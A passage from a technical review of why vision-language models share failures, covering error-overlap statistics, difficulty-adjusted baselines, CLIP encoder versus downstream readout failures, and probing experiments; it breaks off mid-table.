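Commercial models from different developers fail on many of the same questions. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 4.5 Haiku on 17,056 questions from A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about photographs that often require general knowledge. Each model answered every question three times, and the paper counted an error only if the model was wrong every time. The Jaccard overlap between the models' errors was 0.32 to 0.37.

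Hou and colleagues do not compare these figures with chance, but we can do so roughly. Two equally accurate models with independent errors would each have to fail on 48% of the questions to reach an overlap of 0.32. A model that guessed afresh among the four options on each try would be wrong on all three tries only 42% of the time (0.75³). The models surely do better than guessing, so their overlap must exceed chance.

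Some of the excess may come from mistakes in the answer key. If 3% of a test's keys are wrong and two good models are marked wrong on all of those questions, their κ will be about 0.21 even if they err independently on 10% of the rest. The three-tries rule makes this worse, because it removes a model's occasional errors but keeps every failure caused by a wrong key. BlindTest doesn't have this problem, since a program calculates its answers.

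Hou and colleagues also defined 12 types of failure, such as misrecognizing an object, miscounting or lacking knowledge, and had GPT-5 assign one to each wrong answer. When two models missed the same question, their failures were of the same type 71–76% of the time.

This is weaker evidence of a common cause than it seems. A wrong answer to a "how many" question will usually be classified as a counting error, whatever went wrong inside the model, so two models can match on type because they faced the same question. They can also match by chance when some types are common. If one type made up 80% of all errors, two unrelated errors would both be of that type 64% of the time. Some types do seem to be much more common than others, because a classifier that Hou and colleagues trained to predict the type from the image and question had 66% accuracy on GPT-5 Nano's errors, but only 31% when every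 type counted equally. A single model also assigned all the types, so any bias in how it classifies errors would raise the agreement too.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports even stronger agreement across more models. Its test has 522 questions about images and videos that people can answer at a glance but that require some inference, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. People were right 93.1% of the time, while the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. The researchers classified 8,573 failures from 24 models under eleven causes, including misjudging size and misreading which way something faces. For each of the 503 questions that at least five models failed, they measured the share of failing models that had the same cause of failure. The median share was 80%, or 90% when the causes were grouped into three broader families (perception, inference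 about things not shown, and reasoning).

The number of shared failures is unsurprising in itself, because the models failed 68% of the time. If every task were equally hard and errors were independent, practically all 522 tasks would have at least five failures. But 19 tasks had fewer, which suggests that some tasks are much easier than others.

The agreement on causes is more informative, because two failures picked at random from the whole set would share a cause only about 14% of the time, far less often than failures on the same task. But the type of question explains part of the difference. Among tasks about whether something fits or can serve a purpose, misjudged size or fit accounts for 62% of failures, and two random failures would share a cause about 44% of the time. Claude Opus 5 assigned the causes from the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, without the image,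 so it had little evidence beyond the question for why a model had failed.

Guo and colleagues found that the cause depended strongly on the task but hardly at all on the model. All 24 models could have inherited the same weakness from similar encoders, but the result fits equally well if the tasks are hard for any current model. Most of the models come from companies that do not disclose their encoders, so the data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

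### The component-sharing hypothesis

The idea that shared components cause shared failures predates the debate about CLIP in multimodal models. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) were concerned about people whom every automated system rejects, such as a job applicant turned down by several companies' screening software. They proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that systems that share components, such as training data or a pretrained model, will fail the same people more often.

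Their measure, which they call homogenization, divides the observed rate of joint failure by the rate to expect if failures were independent:

H = P(all systems fail) / (P(system 1 fails) × … × P(system k fails)).

In the worked example above, H = 0.20 / 0.09 = 2.2. A value of 1 means the systems fail together only as often as expected by chance. H is easy to interpret, but its upper limit depends on how often the systems fail. It can't exceed 3.3 for two systems that each fail 30% of the time, and it can reach 20 for two that each fail 5% of the time.

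Bommasani and colleagues first tested shared training data, using small models that predict outcomes such as a person's credit risk or employment. They trained the models either on the same examples or on separate examples from the same source. Sharing the examples generally increased joint failure, even though the individual error rates were nearly the same. There were exceptions, and the increase shrank as the training sets grew.

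The researchers tested shared models using CLIP itself and photographs of celebrities. One system predicted whether the person was wearing earrings, and another predicted whether they were wearing a necklace. The researchers built the systems in three ways: by fitting a simple classifier to frozen CLIP features, by fine-tuning CLIP, and by training a network of the same architecture from scratch. The networks trained from scratch had the most joint failure, followed by frozen CLIP and then fine-tuned CLIP. The hypothesis predicts the most joint failure with frozen CLIP and the least with networks trained from scratch.

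Bommasani and colleagues suggest that sharing narrow training data was more harmful than sharing an encoder. The networks trained from scratch had learned only from the celebrity photographs, so they may all have picked up the same quirks of that collection, whereas CLIP's much broader training may have protected the other systems. If so, replacing a shared encoder with separate ones may not reduce shared failures when the new encoders all learn from the same narrow data.

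The comparison between frozen and fine-tuned CLIP fits the hypothesis, as does a similar experiment with a language model, RoBERTa. The CLIP comparison is also closer to the choice that developers of multimodal models face, since most of them start from a pretrained encoder and decide whether to freeze or fine-tune it. But the two systems in the CLIP experiment answered different questions about the same person, so the result may not hold for two multimodal models that answer the same question about the same image.

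*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) cites this work as support for the hypothesis, although the work's results for shared models were mixed. The paper's own contribution is theoretical and concerns shared data. Suppose a kind of case makes up a share p of the population, and several models learn from the same n examples. The probability that the examples include no case of this kind is (1 − p)ⁿ, and all the models may then fail on it, however many are trained. If p is one in a thousand, that probability is 37% with 1,000 examples and 0.7% with 5,000.

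CLIP-family encoders with separate weights could share a weakness in the same way, since they learn from similar captions. Comparing models with different CLIP-family encoders would then underestimate how much encoders contribute to shared failures.

### Item difficulty and the choice of baseline

κ and H both assume that, without a common cause, two models' errors would be independent. That is a poor assumption if some questions are harder than others. Suppose a quarter of a test's questions are so hard that any model fails them 90% of the time, and the rest so easy that any model fails them 10% of the time. Two models whose errors are otherwise independent will each be right on 70% of the test and both wrong on 21%. Their κ is 0.57, slightly more than in the worked example, yet within each group of questions it is exactly zero.

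Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how much this matters in practice. They reanalysed answers from the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, with a baseline from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty term d and a weight a, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones:

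P(model j is right on question i) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ),

where Φ converts any number into a probability. The excess correlation between two models is whatever remains after subtracting these predictions from their actual results. When Jo and colleagues left difficulty out, the correlations were strongly positive. Including it shrank them considerably, and some became slightly negative.

The models may still share weaknesses. Jo and colleagues couldn't observe difficulty directly, so they estimated it from the same models' answers. In a second experiment, they started with only OpenAI's models and found almost no excess correlation between them, because any question that they all missed looked difficult. The correlation between OpenAI's models rose as the researchers added models from other companies. They found the same pattern with models that predict people's incomes, where random forests, which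 are classifiers built from many decision trees, seemed unrelated to one another until other types of model were included.

Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any amount of agreement. If the baseline allows each question a hidden property that determines exactly which models will get it right, that property accounts for all the agreement and leaves no correlation between the models to explain. There is therefore no neutral baseline, and anyone who claims that models agree "too much" needs to specify what they are comparing the agreement with.

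A study of encoders should estimate question difficulty from models without a CLIP-family encoder, or from people working under a time limit. If every model in the sample uses CLIP, questions that are hard only because of CLIP will look hard in general, and adjusting for difficulty will hide the effect being studied. However, people find nearly all of MMVP and BlindTest easy, so their results would hardly distinguish one question from another.

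### Isolating the encoder

To attribute shared failures to an encoder, a study has to show that models with the same encoder fail on the same items more often than models with different encoders, at similar accuracy and on questions of similar difficulty. The cleanest design would combine two encoders with two language models into four multimodal models, all trained on the same data with the same type of connector. Of the six possible pairs of these models, two share only the encoder, two share only the language model, and two share neither part. If the encoder causes shared failures, κ should be higher for the pairs that share only the encoder than for the pairs that share neither part. The pairs that share only the language model show how much overlap the language model produces.

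The models being compared need to be matched on accuracy, even though κ corrects for it. Kim and colleagues estimated how much different factors add to the rate of identical wrong answers. On HELM, sharing a developer added about 2 percentage points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average had a rate about 13.5 points higher than two average models. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, sharing a developer added 6.6 points and the same difference in accuracy added about 5. A study that compared strong models that share an encoder with weaker models that don't could therefore find a difference that the encoders didn't cause.

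Researchers could run the same kind of regression on existing models and add a variable for the encoder, ideally one that separates identical frozen weights from shared starting weights or a shared recipe. When estimating uncertainty, they would have to account for the overlap between pairs. Ten models make 45 pairs, but each model appears in nine of them, so one unusual model can affect a fifth of the data. Researchers could shuffle the encoder labels among the models many times to see how often a difference as large as the observed one arises by chance.

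The control pairs that MMVP lacks would help here too. If CLIP causes the shared failures, the failures of models that use it should overlap more on CLIP-blind pairs than on similar pairs that CLIP separates clearly.

There doesn't seem to be a published study of multimodal language models that makes this comparison with both accuracy and difficulty matched. The nearest is by Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, who measured how the errors of 17 models from eight families correlate on three sets of questions about images. The average correlation was higher within families than between them on all three:

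| Test | Within families | Between families | Effective number of independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (general questions) | 0.67 | 0.53 | 2.9 |
| TextVQA (reading text in images) | 0.59 | 0.46 | 3.6 |
| GQA (questions about objects and their relations) | 0.73 | 0.58 | 2.5 |

These families are groups of related models, such as Qwen2.5-VL or LLaVA, and differ in much more than their encoders. Some members are nearly the same model. Of the 15 within-family pairs, ten are pairs of Qwen2.5-VL models, and three of those models are fine-tuned versions of the 7B model. Another pair is Molmo2-8B run with two different prompts. High correlations between such similar models are to be expected.

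A family can also contain different encoders. The LLaVA family in this study consists of LLaVA-OneVision, which uses SigLIP, and LLaVA-NeXT, which uses OpenAI's CLIP. Qwen3-VL and Molmo 2 count as separate families, although both use encoders that started from SigLIP 2. Regrouping Bugaud's 17 models by encoder would be an easy first test of the encoder explanation, though differences in language models and training data would remain.

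The correlations between families are perhaps the more important result. Bugaud's formula for the effective number of models gives 17 for 17 unrelated models and 1 for 17 identical ones. If every pair of models correlated at 0.53 on VQAv2, with no additional similarity within families, the effective number would rise only from 2.9 to about 3.1. Most of the redundancy therefore comes from errors that models share across families. Similar encoders could explain these shared errors, but so could hard or badly labelled questions, and equally well, since Bugaud did not adjust for difficulty.

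*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) provides less direct evidence. It compared image classifiers and found that their errors became less correlated as their training differed more. Changing only the random starting weights reduced the correlation least. Changing the training settings, architecture or training framework reduced it more, in that order, and changing the dataset reduced it most. This supports the idea that a common origin leads to common errors. It also suggests that two encoders trained on similar data may share more errors than their separate weights would imply.

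Athreya and Malladi's comparison with people is weak evidence that error patterns differ within the CLIP family. On a test of recognizing objects from silhouettes, CLIP was about as accurate as people, and its errors matched theirs almost as well as people's errors matched one another's. SigLIP was more accurate, but its errors had little in common with people's, so they probably differ from CLIP's too. LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP, had the highest κ with people among seven open multimodal models, as one would expect if it had inherited CLIP's errors. But Athreya and Malladi did not compare LLaVA-1.5 with CLIP directly, and the test had only 80 images.

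Zhang's blurring experiment found that six multimodal models tended to ignore changes to the same images, but this doesn't show that they fail on the same images. On MMVP, Qwen3-VL made fewer errors on the questions where blurring affected it least (15%) than on those where blurring affected it most (25%). Zhang also shows six questions that Qwen3-VL, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5 all got wrong with over 99% confidence. These are examples of shared failure, but they were hand-picked, so they don't indicate how common it is.

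### How much agreement between models is worth

Shared failures matter in practice because people often treat agreement between models as a sign that an answer is right. Suppose three models are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, all three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and all three are wrong 0.8% of the time (0.2³). When they agree, the answer is therefore right with probability

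0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008) = 98.5%.

Now suppose that the models have a common blind spot covering 12% of the questions, on which all three fail, and that their errors on the remaining 88% are independent. To be right 80% of the time overall, each model must be right on 0.80 / 0.88 = 90.9% of the remaining questions. All three are then right on 0.88 × 0.909³ = 66.1% of all questions and wrong on 12.1%, so a unanimous answer is right with probability

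0.661 / (0.661 + 0.121) = 84.6%.

Each model scores the same in both cases, but a unanimous answer is wrong about ten times as often in the second. The models also agree more often in the second case, on 78% of questions instead of 52%, which could make them seem more trustworthy. The κ between any two of them is 0.55, close to the value in the earlier worked example.

Adding more models with the same blind spot makes unanimity less reliable. With ten such models, a unanimous answer is right only 74% of the time. Each additional model occasionally makes a mistake of its own, so fewer correct answers are unanimous, but all ten still give the same wrong answer on every item in the blind spot. If the errors were independent, a unanimous answer from ten models would almost never be wrong.

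A shared blind spot also makes majority voting less accurate, though the effect is smaller. Three models with independent errors would reach 89.6% by majority vote, compared with 86.0% if they share the blind spot. With real models, the benefit of voting can be small. In Bugaud's results on VQAv2, a vote among all 17 models, weighted by accuracy, was right 86.7% of the time, compared with 86.3% for the best single model. A vote among eight models, one from each family, scored 86.6%, so including the other nine added only 0.1 percentage points.

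The same problem arises when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used language models in place of an answer key and found that these judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. The overestimate was often larger for models from the judge's own developer. A multimodal model that checks another's reading of an image could fail in the same way if both models share a blind spot, so it makes sense to measure how often they make the same errors on questions with known answers before relying on the check.

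## Comparing systems that read the same encoder in different ways

Researchers can test the encoder explanation by keeping the encoder's weights fixed and changing the reader, meaning everything that turns the encoder's output into an answer. If one reader fails on a set of images and another succeeds, the output contained the needed information and the first reader failed to use it. If every reader fails, the cause remains unclear, because the information may be missing or nobody may have built the right reader yet.

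### Separating nearly identical vectors

MMVP's similarity threshold allows angles of up to 18 degrees, which leaves a trained reader something to work with. A linear reader separates two unit vectors u and v best by projecting them onto the direction of u − v. The two projections then differ by

‖u − v‖ = √(2(1 − cos(u, v))),

which is 0.32 at MMVP's threshold of 0.95 and 0.10 at 0.995. The encoder gives the same image the same vector every time, so a trained network can multiply even a small gap until it decides the answer.

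A high similarity can also come from something that all the vectors have in common. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings*, give the example of (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10), which have a cosine similarity of 0.989. Subtracting 11 from every number leaves (−1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Real CLIP vectors have a common part too. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, found that CLIP's image vectors lie on a shell that is not centred on the origin. If the common part makes up a share c of each vector's squared length and is perpendicular to the rest, the similarity of what remains is

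(cos(u, v) − c) / (1 − c).

With c = 0.8, for example, a similarity of 0.95 falls to 0.75.

*Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) points out that two images with opposite labels may share enough other content to justify a high similarity, so a high score is not necessarily a mistake. For example, two photographs of the same dog beside the same table are alike in almost everything, even if the dog is on the left in one and on the right in the other. To tell them apart, a system that reads the encoder needs the direction in which their embeddings differ.

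That direction also has to work for new images, since any two different vectors can be separated somehow. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, tested this with analogies between CLIP's summary vectors. They started with the vector for a bowl under a table, subtracted the one for a mug under the table and added the one for a mug on the table. Of four bowl images, the one with the bowl on the table should then have the closest vector to the result. This worked only 9% of the time, averaged over four CLIP-type models, compared with 61% for the same test with colours. Random choice would give 25%, but the four options included the bowl under the table, where the sum started. The step from "under" to "on" was probably too small, or varied too much between objects, to bring the result closer to a different image. So the summary vector seems to represent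 colour much more consistently than position.

LLaVA-type models read the patch tokens instead, which can differ much more between such images.

### The same encoder in CLIP and in three generative models

Kamath, Hessel and Chang also made What'sUp, a set of 820 photographs in 205 groups of four. In the first part, an object is on, under, left of or right of a table or chair. In the second, an object is in front of, behind, left of or right of another on a black tabletop. The researchers used a tripod and changed little except the objects' positions. A model that relies only on mugs usually being on tables will therefore fail on the photograph of a mug under one. The researchers estimated human accuracy at 100% from a sample of 100 items, while CLIP-ViT-L/14 chose the right one of four captions for 26.1% of the photographs.

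*Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, revised 2025) splits each group into two pairs and compares CLIP-ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels with three generative models that use the same frozen encoder. CLIP picked the caption with the higher cosine similarity, and the generative models answered a question in words. The table shows pair accuracy, for which guessing gives 25%.

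| | Left/right, first part | On/under | Left/right, second part | Front/behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.9% | 23.3% | 10.8% | 7.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 98.1% | 60.2% | 100% | 97.1% |
| Phi-3-V | 100% | 70.9% | 100% | 13.7% |
| LLaMA-3-V | 80.6% | 20.4% | 46.1% | 41.2% |
| Average similarity of the two images in CLIP | 0.995 | 0.971 | 0.955 | 0.902 |

In the first column, the summary vectors for the two images are less than 6 degrees apart on average. CLIP got two of the 103 pairs right and LLaVA-1.5 got 101. CLIP picked the same caption for both images in 97 pairs. To get a pair right, it has to prefer the correct caption for each image. If u and v are the image vectors and δ is the difference between the caption vectors, u·δ must be positive and v·δ negative, but the two values can differ by at most ‖u − v‖ · ‖δ‖. *Readout Blindness* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that captions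 with the two objects swapped were typically 0.23 apart in a smaller CLIP model. With images 0.10 apart, the limit would be 0.023, so even a slight preference for one caption could decide both answers.

The gap remains when the generative models don't write out their answers. The 2025 revision also scored them with VQAScore, which uses the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether an image matches a caption. LLaVA-1.5 still scored 93.2% on the left/right pairs in the first part.

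Generative models with the same frozen encoder can fail on quite different things. Phi-3-V got 13.7% of the front/behind pairs right, while LLaVA-1.5 got 97.1%. If both read the same layer, nearly all of Phi-3-V's errors on those pairs were failures to use information the encoder had provided. LLaMA-3-V did no better than CLIP on the on/under pairs.

These scores are best cases, because Li, Koh and Du tried several wordings and kept the ones that worked. Asking LLaVA-1.5 to "Answer on or under" gave a low score. When they offered all four options, LLaVA-1.5 was right on 62.1% of the photographs in the first part of What'sUp, and it got whole groups of four right only 14.6% of the time. On the second part, *Readout Blindness* reports that LLaVA-1.5 got 65.1% of individual answers right, where Li, Koh and Du found 98.5% or more. Choosing the best wording is a reasonable way to show that the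 information is present, but it exaggerates how reliably LLaVA-1.5 uses it.

### Pairs chosen because CLIP confuses them

MMVP and MMVP-VLM are harder tests than What'sUp because What'sUp's photographs weren't selected to confuse CLIP. On MMVP-VLM, CLIP got 20.7% of the pairs right and LLaVA-1.5 got 49.6% in the 2025 revision. The 2024 version reported only 28.2% for LLaVA-1.5, based on its written answers. The model's weights were the same, so much of the increase probably comes from the change in scoring, although the revision also corrected some mislabelled images.

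On MMVP, LLaVA-1.5 got 25.3% of the pairs right, against 14.0% for CLIP with the questions rewritten as captions. Li, Koh and Du also compared the probabilities of the two answers across each pair of images, much as *NaturalBench* did, so that the model had to give each image a different answer. LLaVA-1.5 then got 73.3% right and CLIP 64.0%, with chance at 50%. If the models guessed whenever they couldn't tell the two images apart, LLaVA-1.5 correctly distinguished the images in about 47% of the pairs and CLIP in 28%. For many MMVP pairs, then, a difference that CLIP encoded reached LLaVA-1.5's output but was too weak to change the answer.

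M3ID, a method that changes how LLaVA-1.5 selects each word, had a smaller effect. It computes the next word's probabilities with and without the image and amplifies the difference. This raised pair accuracy on MMVP from 25.3% to 31.3%, or nine more pairs, without changing any weights.

The revision extends the comparison to other tests, including Winoground. Each of Winoground's 400 items has two images and two captions made of the same words, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The generative models beat CLIP on many of these tests, but not all. On COCO-Counterfactuals, a set of artificially generated image pairs, CLIP got 87.7% of the pairs right and LLaVA-1.5 got 57.9%, so CLIP must have succeeded on at least 70% of the pairs where LLaVA-1.5 failed. Most of those failures were probably use failures, although the test's creators used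 CLIP to help choose the images, which may favour it. Li, Koh and Du suggest that LLaVA's training includes too few of the rare concepts that CLIP learned from the web.

### What makes the better reader better

LLaVA-1.5 differs from CLIP in its training data, its language model and the tokens it reads, and it also receives a question. Li, Koh and Du changed these four factors one or two at a time.

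**Training data.** They turned LLaVA-1.5's training data into captions and fine-tuned CLIP on them with the image encoder frozen. About 13,000 of the samples mention left or right. Fine-tuning raised pair accuracy on the left/right pairs from the first part from 1.9% to 2.0%, and adding captions with the direction reversed lowered it to 1.0%.

Replacing CLIP's text encoder with one made from the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-2 gave 1.0%, or 2.9% with the reversed captions. These were short runs with batches of 512, so much larger contrastive training might still succeed. The text side does matter for some kinds of information. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) improved CLIP's matching of colours and other attributes to objects by applying one trained matrix to its text vectors.

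**Patch tokens.** On these same left/right pairs, LLaVA-1.5's score fell from 68.9% to 8.7% when it received only the summary vector. The 68.9% is lower than the released model's 93.2% because it comes from a version the researchers trained themselves. The drop suggests that the summary vector holds little usable information about left and right, though a model trained on a single token may also have learned to use it less well.

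**Position embeddings.** Li, Koh and Du also trained small networks to match captions to all 576 patch tokens, both with and without added position embeddings. A weighted average of patch tokens doesn't depend on the order of the patches, so it preserves an object's location only if the tokens themselves encode it. The researchers conclude that patch tokens and position embeddings both contribute to the generative models' advantage.

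Finally, they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 to turn an image and a question into a single vector, which they compared with caption vectors by cosine similarity, as in CLIP. This model got 37.8% of the MMVP-VLM pairs right with the question in the prompt and 11.9% without it. On MMVP, the scores were 30.0% and 9.3%. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on generating text. The question lets the model give more weight to the relevant detail instead of having to summarise everything in the image at once.

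### Reading direction without training

A trained reader may succeed by using its own knowledge rather than the encoder's output. *Readout Blindness* shows how large this effect can be. On a test in which captions swap who does what to whom, LLaVA-1.5 scored 93.3% with the right images and 88.5% with unrelated ones. Pair accuracy on What'sUp avoids this problem because the question stays the same while the correct answer changes with the image.

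*Readout Blindness* also introduces a readout method that requires no training. It compares the CLIP vector for each object's name with every patch, averages the positions of the patches that match, and checks which object's average is further left. On 3,918 left/right items, CLIP's own score was right 49.6% of the time, while the new method was right 90.5% of the time using the same frozen encoder. With unrelated images, the new method's accuracy fell to 49.0%. LLaVA-1.5 scored 65.7% on these items. For CLIP models, the method computes its patch features from the output of the second-to-last layer, which is also the layer LLaVA reads.

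The method takes each patch's position from the grid, so it shows that the features identify which object is where, not that they encode "left". In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) mirrored only the position code inside the encoder and left the pixels unchanged, so the encoder treated a patch on the left as if it were on the right. Three models, from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 series, then gave the answer they would give for the flipped image on 84–93% of left/right questions. Mirroring the position numbers in the language model changed at most 2.8% of the answers that had been right for both the original and the flipped image.

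The first figure is probably too high as a measure of direction, because with two options any disturbance that changes the answer counts as a success. Shifting the code by half the grid also reversed most answers. Still, removing the encoder's horizontal position code brought accuracy down to near chance, so these encoders evidently supply the direction. The models' remaining errors look more like failures to use that information. In 64–93% of their errors about left and right or up and down, they gave the same relation when Cui and colleagues swapped the two objects in the question. A model might do this because it ignores which object the question is about, but also because it can't locate the objects.

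Using the same reader with different encoders can also show how the encoders differ. On the first part of What'sUp, which has four options, a version of the untrained reader scored 41.2% with CLIP-ViT-B/16 and 80.4% with SigLIP 2. But giving more weight to the best-matching patches raised CLIP's score to 60.8%, so part of the apparent difference between the encoders came from the reader's settings.

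### Making up for weakened features

Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, damaged CLIP's output on purpose to see how much a language model could recover. They used LLaVA-1.5 and other models with the same CLIP encoder, and 2,840 labelled parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear. At each layer of the language model, they converted the tokens for the part into a ranking of words and noted the rank r of the right word. The score is

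1 − log r / log V,

where V is the number of words and word pieces in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a score of 0.9 means that the right word ranks about third. Only the best-scoring patch of each part counts.

The researchers then blocked the part's patches from taking in information from the rest of the image. Blocking it in the language model alone lowered scores only slightly, so the encoder normally supplies most of what is needed. Blocking it in both networks lowered scores sharply. When they blocked it only in the encoder, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 recovered most of the loss, and the smaller models recovered less.

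The language model can arrive at "ear" without creating visual information. The blocked patches still represent a pointed shape and the other patches still represent a cat, so the model can combine the two. It may also partly guess from what it has learned about cats.

The language model couldn't redo all of the encoder's work. With only the last six of the encoder's 24 layers blocked, the 13-billion-parameter model did almost as well as with none blocked, but with the last 18 blocked, it did about as badly as with all 24 blocked. Leaving the first six layers intact therefore made almost no difference, which suggests that the middle layers extract the visual features that the language model can't replace. Takishita and colleagues instead conclude that the first six layers extract them. The experiment removed information from chosen patches, so it doesn't show how well language models cope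 with CLIP's natural weaknesses.

### How much of the encoder explanation survives

These comparisons refute the claim that later components can't tell CLIP-blind pairs apart. LLaVA-1.5 told apart nearly all of the left/right pairs in What'sUp, even in the benchmark's first part, where the summary vectors are on average much more similar than MMVP's threshold requires. High similarity between summary vectors is therefore poor evidence of an encoding failure in a model that reads patch tokens.

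These results don't rule out the encoder as the cause of the remaining failures. LLaVA-1.5 still missed about half of the MMVP-VLM pairs, and some of its successes may have been lucky guesses. If it guessed whenever it couldn't tell two images apart, it could reliably separate only about a third of the pairs, since 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.25 ≈ 0.50. Success on What'sUp is weak evidence about these pairs, because its photographs show a few household objects against a plain background, while many MMVP-VLM questions concern small details.

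An encoder can also contribute to a failure when its output contains the needed information. If a detail is faint or spread over many tokens, a language model may need far more training to use it than a developer can provide, and an encoder that represents the detail more clearly would help. For the pairs that LLaVA-1.5 still misses, a probe trained on the specific detail is a stronger test of whether the information is present than another general-purpose language model, because the probe has only one thing to learn.

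## Probing where the visual information is lost

A probe predicts one fact from the vectors inside a frozen network. If it succeeds on images it was not trained on, the fact is present at that point in the network. A tester can place a probe at each stage between the image and the answer.

### Training a probe and checking it

Suppose a model often gives the wrong answer when asked whether two circles overlap. A program can draw thousands of circle pairs and record the right answer for each. The tester passes these images through the model without changing its weights and saves the vectors at three places: the encoder's output, the connector's output and the layers of the language model. The simplest probe averages the patch tokens z₁, …, zₙ into one vector z and computes

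p(overlap | z) = σ(w·z + b),

where σ, as in SigLIP's loss, turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts only w and b. Because w·z = (1/n) Σᵢ w·zᵢ, this probe in effect scores every patch separately and averages the scores. It can therefore pick up a local clue, such as a patch in which the two colours meet. It can't compare two particular patches, so a fact that depends on such a comparison may need a probe that reads the tokens individually.

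A probe's accuracy on its training images is not reliable evidence that the encoder preserved the visual information. If each image vector has 1,152 numbers, a linear probe can typically fit any yes-or-no labels for up to 1,153 images, even random ones. Testing therefore requires separate images, and all views of the same object must be in the same set, either training or test.

Retraining the probe on shuffled labels shows how well it can score by luck. In a test with 100 objects, 5% of the probes trained on shuffled labels scored above about 0.58, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.56 from a probe trained on the real labels would therefore be no evidence that the encoder represents the fact.

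The connector receives only the encoder's output, so it can't add visual information. But it can make information easier to read, so a probe may do slightly better after the connector than before it. A large fall in probe accuracy from one stage to the next suggests that the information was lost there or changed into a form the probe can't read.

### Sorting the errors

The tester then asks the model the same question about the same test images. If the model is wrong and the probe on the encoder's output is right, the error is probably a use failure. If both are wrong, it may be an encoding failure, but a better probe might have succeeded.

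Even without the results for individual images, two totals give a minimum. Let p be the probe's accuracy and m the model's. The probe must be right on at least p − m of the images where the model is wrong, which is a share of

(p − m) / (1 − m)

of the model's errors. Some of the probe's right answers may be lucky, though. If it reads the fact in a share s of the images and guesses among k options in the rest, then

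s = (kp − 1) / (k − 1).

A probe with 80% accuracy on yes-or-no questions may be reading the fact in only 60% of the images and guessing correctly on half of the rest. Questions with many possible answers are better because guesses are rarely correct.

### Circles and line crossings

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues applied this method to two of the seven BlindTest tasks. They drew 11,100 new images of two circles and 6,300 of two lines, and used about 80% of the circle images and 70% of the line images for training. They averaged the patch tokens and fitted a linear probe, first before the connector and then after it. They tested the smallest LLaVA-OneVision, which has 0.5 billion parameters and a SigLIP encoder, and Phi-3.5, which has 4.2 billion parameters and a CLIP encoder.

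The probes were right on at least 99.47% of the test images in both tasks before the connector, and on at least 99.58% after it. The models themselves scored 33.14% and 37.78% on line crossings, where always giving the same answer scores 33.33%. On the circles, they scored 73.21% and 83.63%. Nearly all of these errors must be use failures, since the encoder could have lost the information only on the few images where the probes were wrong.

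Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues expect the same of larger and commercial models. That is reasonable for larger models with the same encoder, but it is a guess for commercial models, whose encoders are mostly unknown. They chose the two tasks because their images were the simplest, so the result may not hold for interlocking pentagons or coloured paths.

The probes had an advantage over the models because they were trained on thousands of labelled drawings of the same kind as those in the test. In a further experiment, probes trained on circles whose edges overlapped or were separated by 5% of the diameter were also perfect when the distance was 25%, but probes trained only at 25% did poorly at 5%. The encoder's output was equally informative in both cases, but probes trained only on easy examples could not use it on hard ones.

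### Counting coloured blocks

In a 2026 test with three-dimensional objects, researchers went further by probing the encoder and the connector and then training the language model on the same task. Each object consists of 10 to 15 connected cubes in up to 12 colours, and the model receives views of it from two opposite sides. One task is to count the cubes of each colour, and an answer is correct only if every count is correct.

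Thirty people each answered one such question, and 28 (93.3%) were right. The best of 16 models, Gemma 4 31B with reasoning, scored 7.2%. Qwen3.5-27B scored 3.0% without reasoning.

The designers checked in two ways whether the low score had a trivial cause, such as the demanding answer format. First, they asked about one colour at a time, which barely raised the share of correct counts for colours present in the object, from 32.5% to 33.2% across 12 open models. Then they drew the same blocks as separate flat tiles and asked for the same list. Qwen3.5-27B scored 52.4%, and most of its remaining mistakes were calling one gold block yellow. With gold and yellow counted as one colour, it scored only 6.0% on the three-dimensional objects but 89.8% on the tiles, so it can evidently count coloured squares and fill in the list.

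The model counted an average of 14.9 blocks per object, but the true average was 11.4. It may have counted some blocks twice because they were visible from both sides, but the designers did not test this directly.

The first probes were linear and used averaged patch tokens from 14 encoders, with about 80 objects at a time. None recovered the full list of counts for more than 3.5% of the objects. From these results alone, the probe and Qwen3.5-27B would have appeared to fail together, which would have suggested an encoding failure.

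They then generated 800 new objects for training and tried two probes that read the tokens individually. The attention probe learns which tokens to draw on before it combines them. The token-sum probe estimates how much each token adds to the count of each colour, then sums these amounts. The table shows how often each reader got all the counts right on the same 100 test objects.

| Reader | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma 4 31B |
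|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers, without reasoning | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Linear probe on averaged tokens, encoder output | 21.0% | 15.0% |
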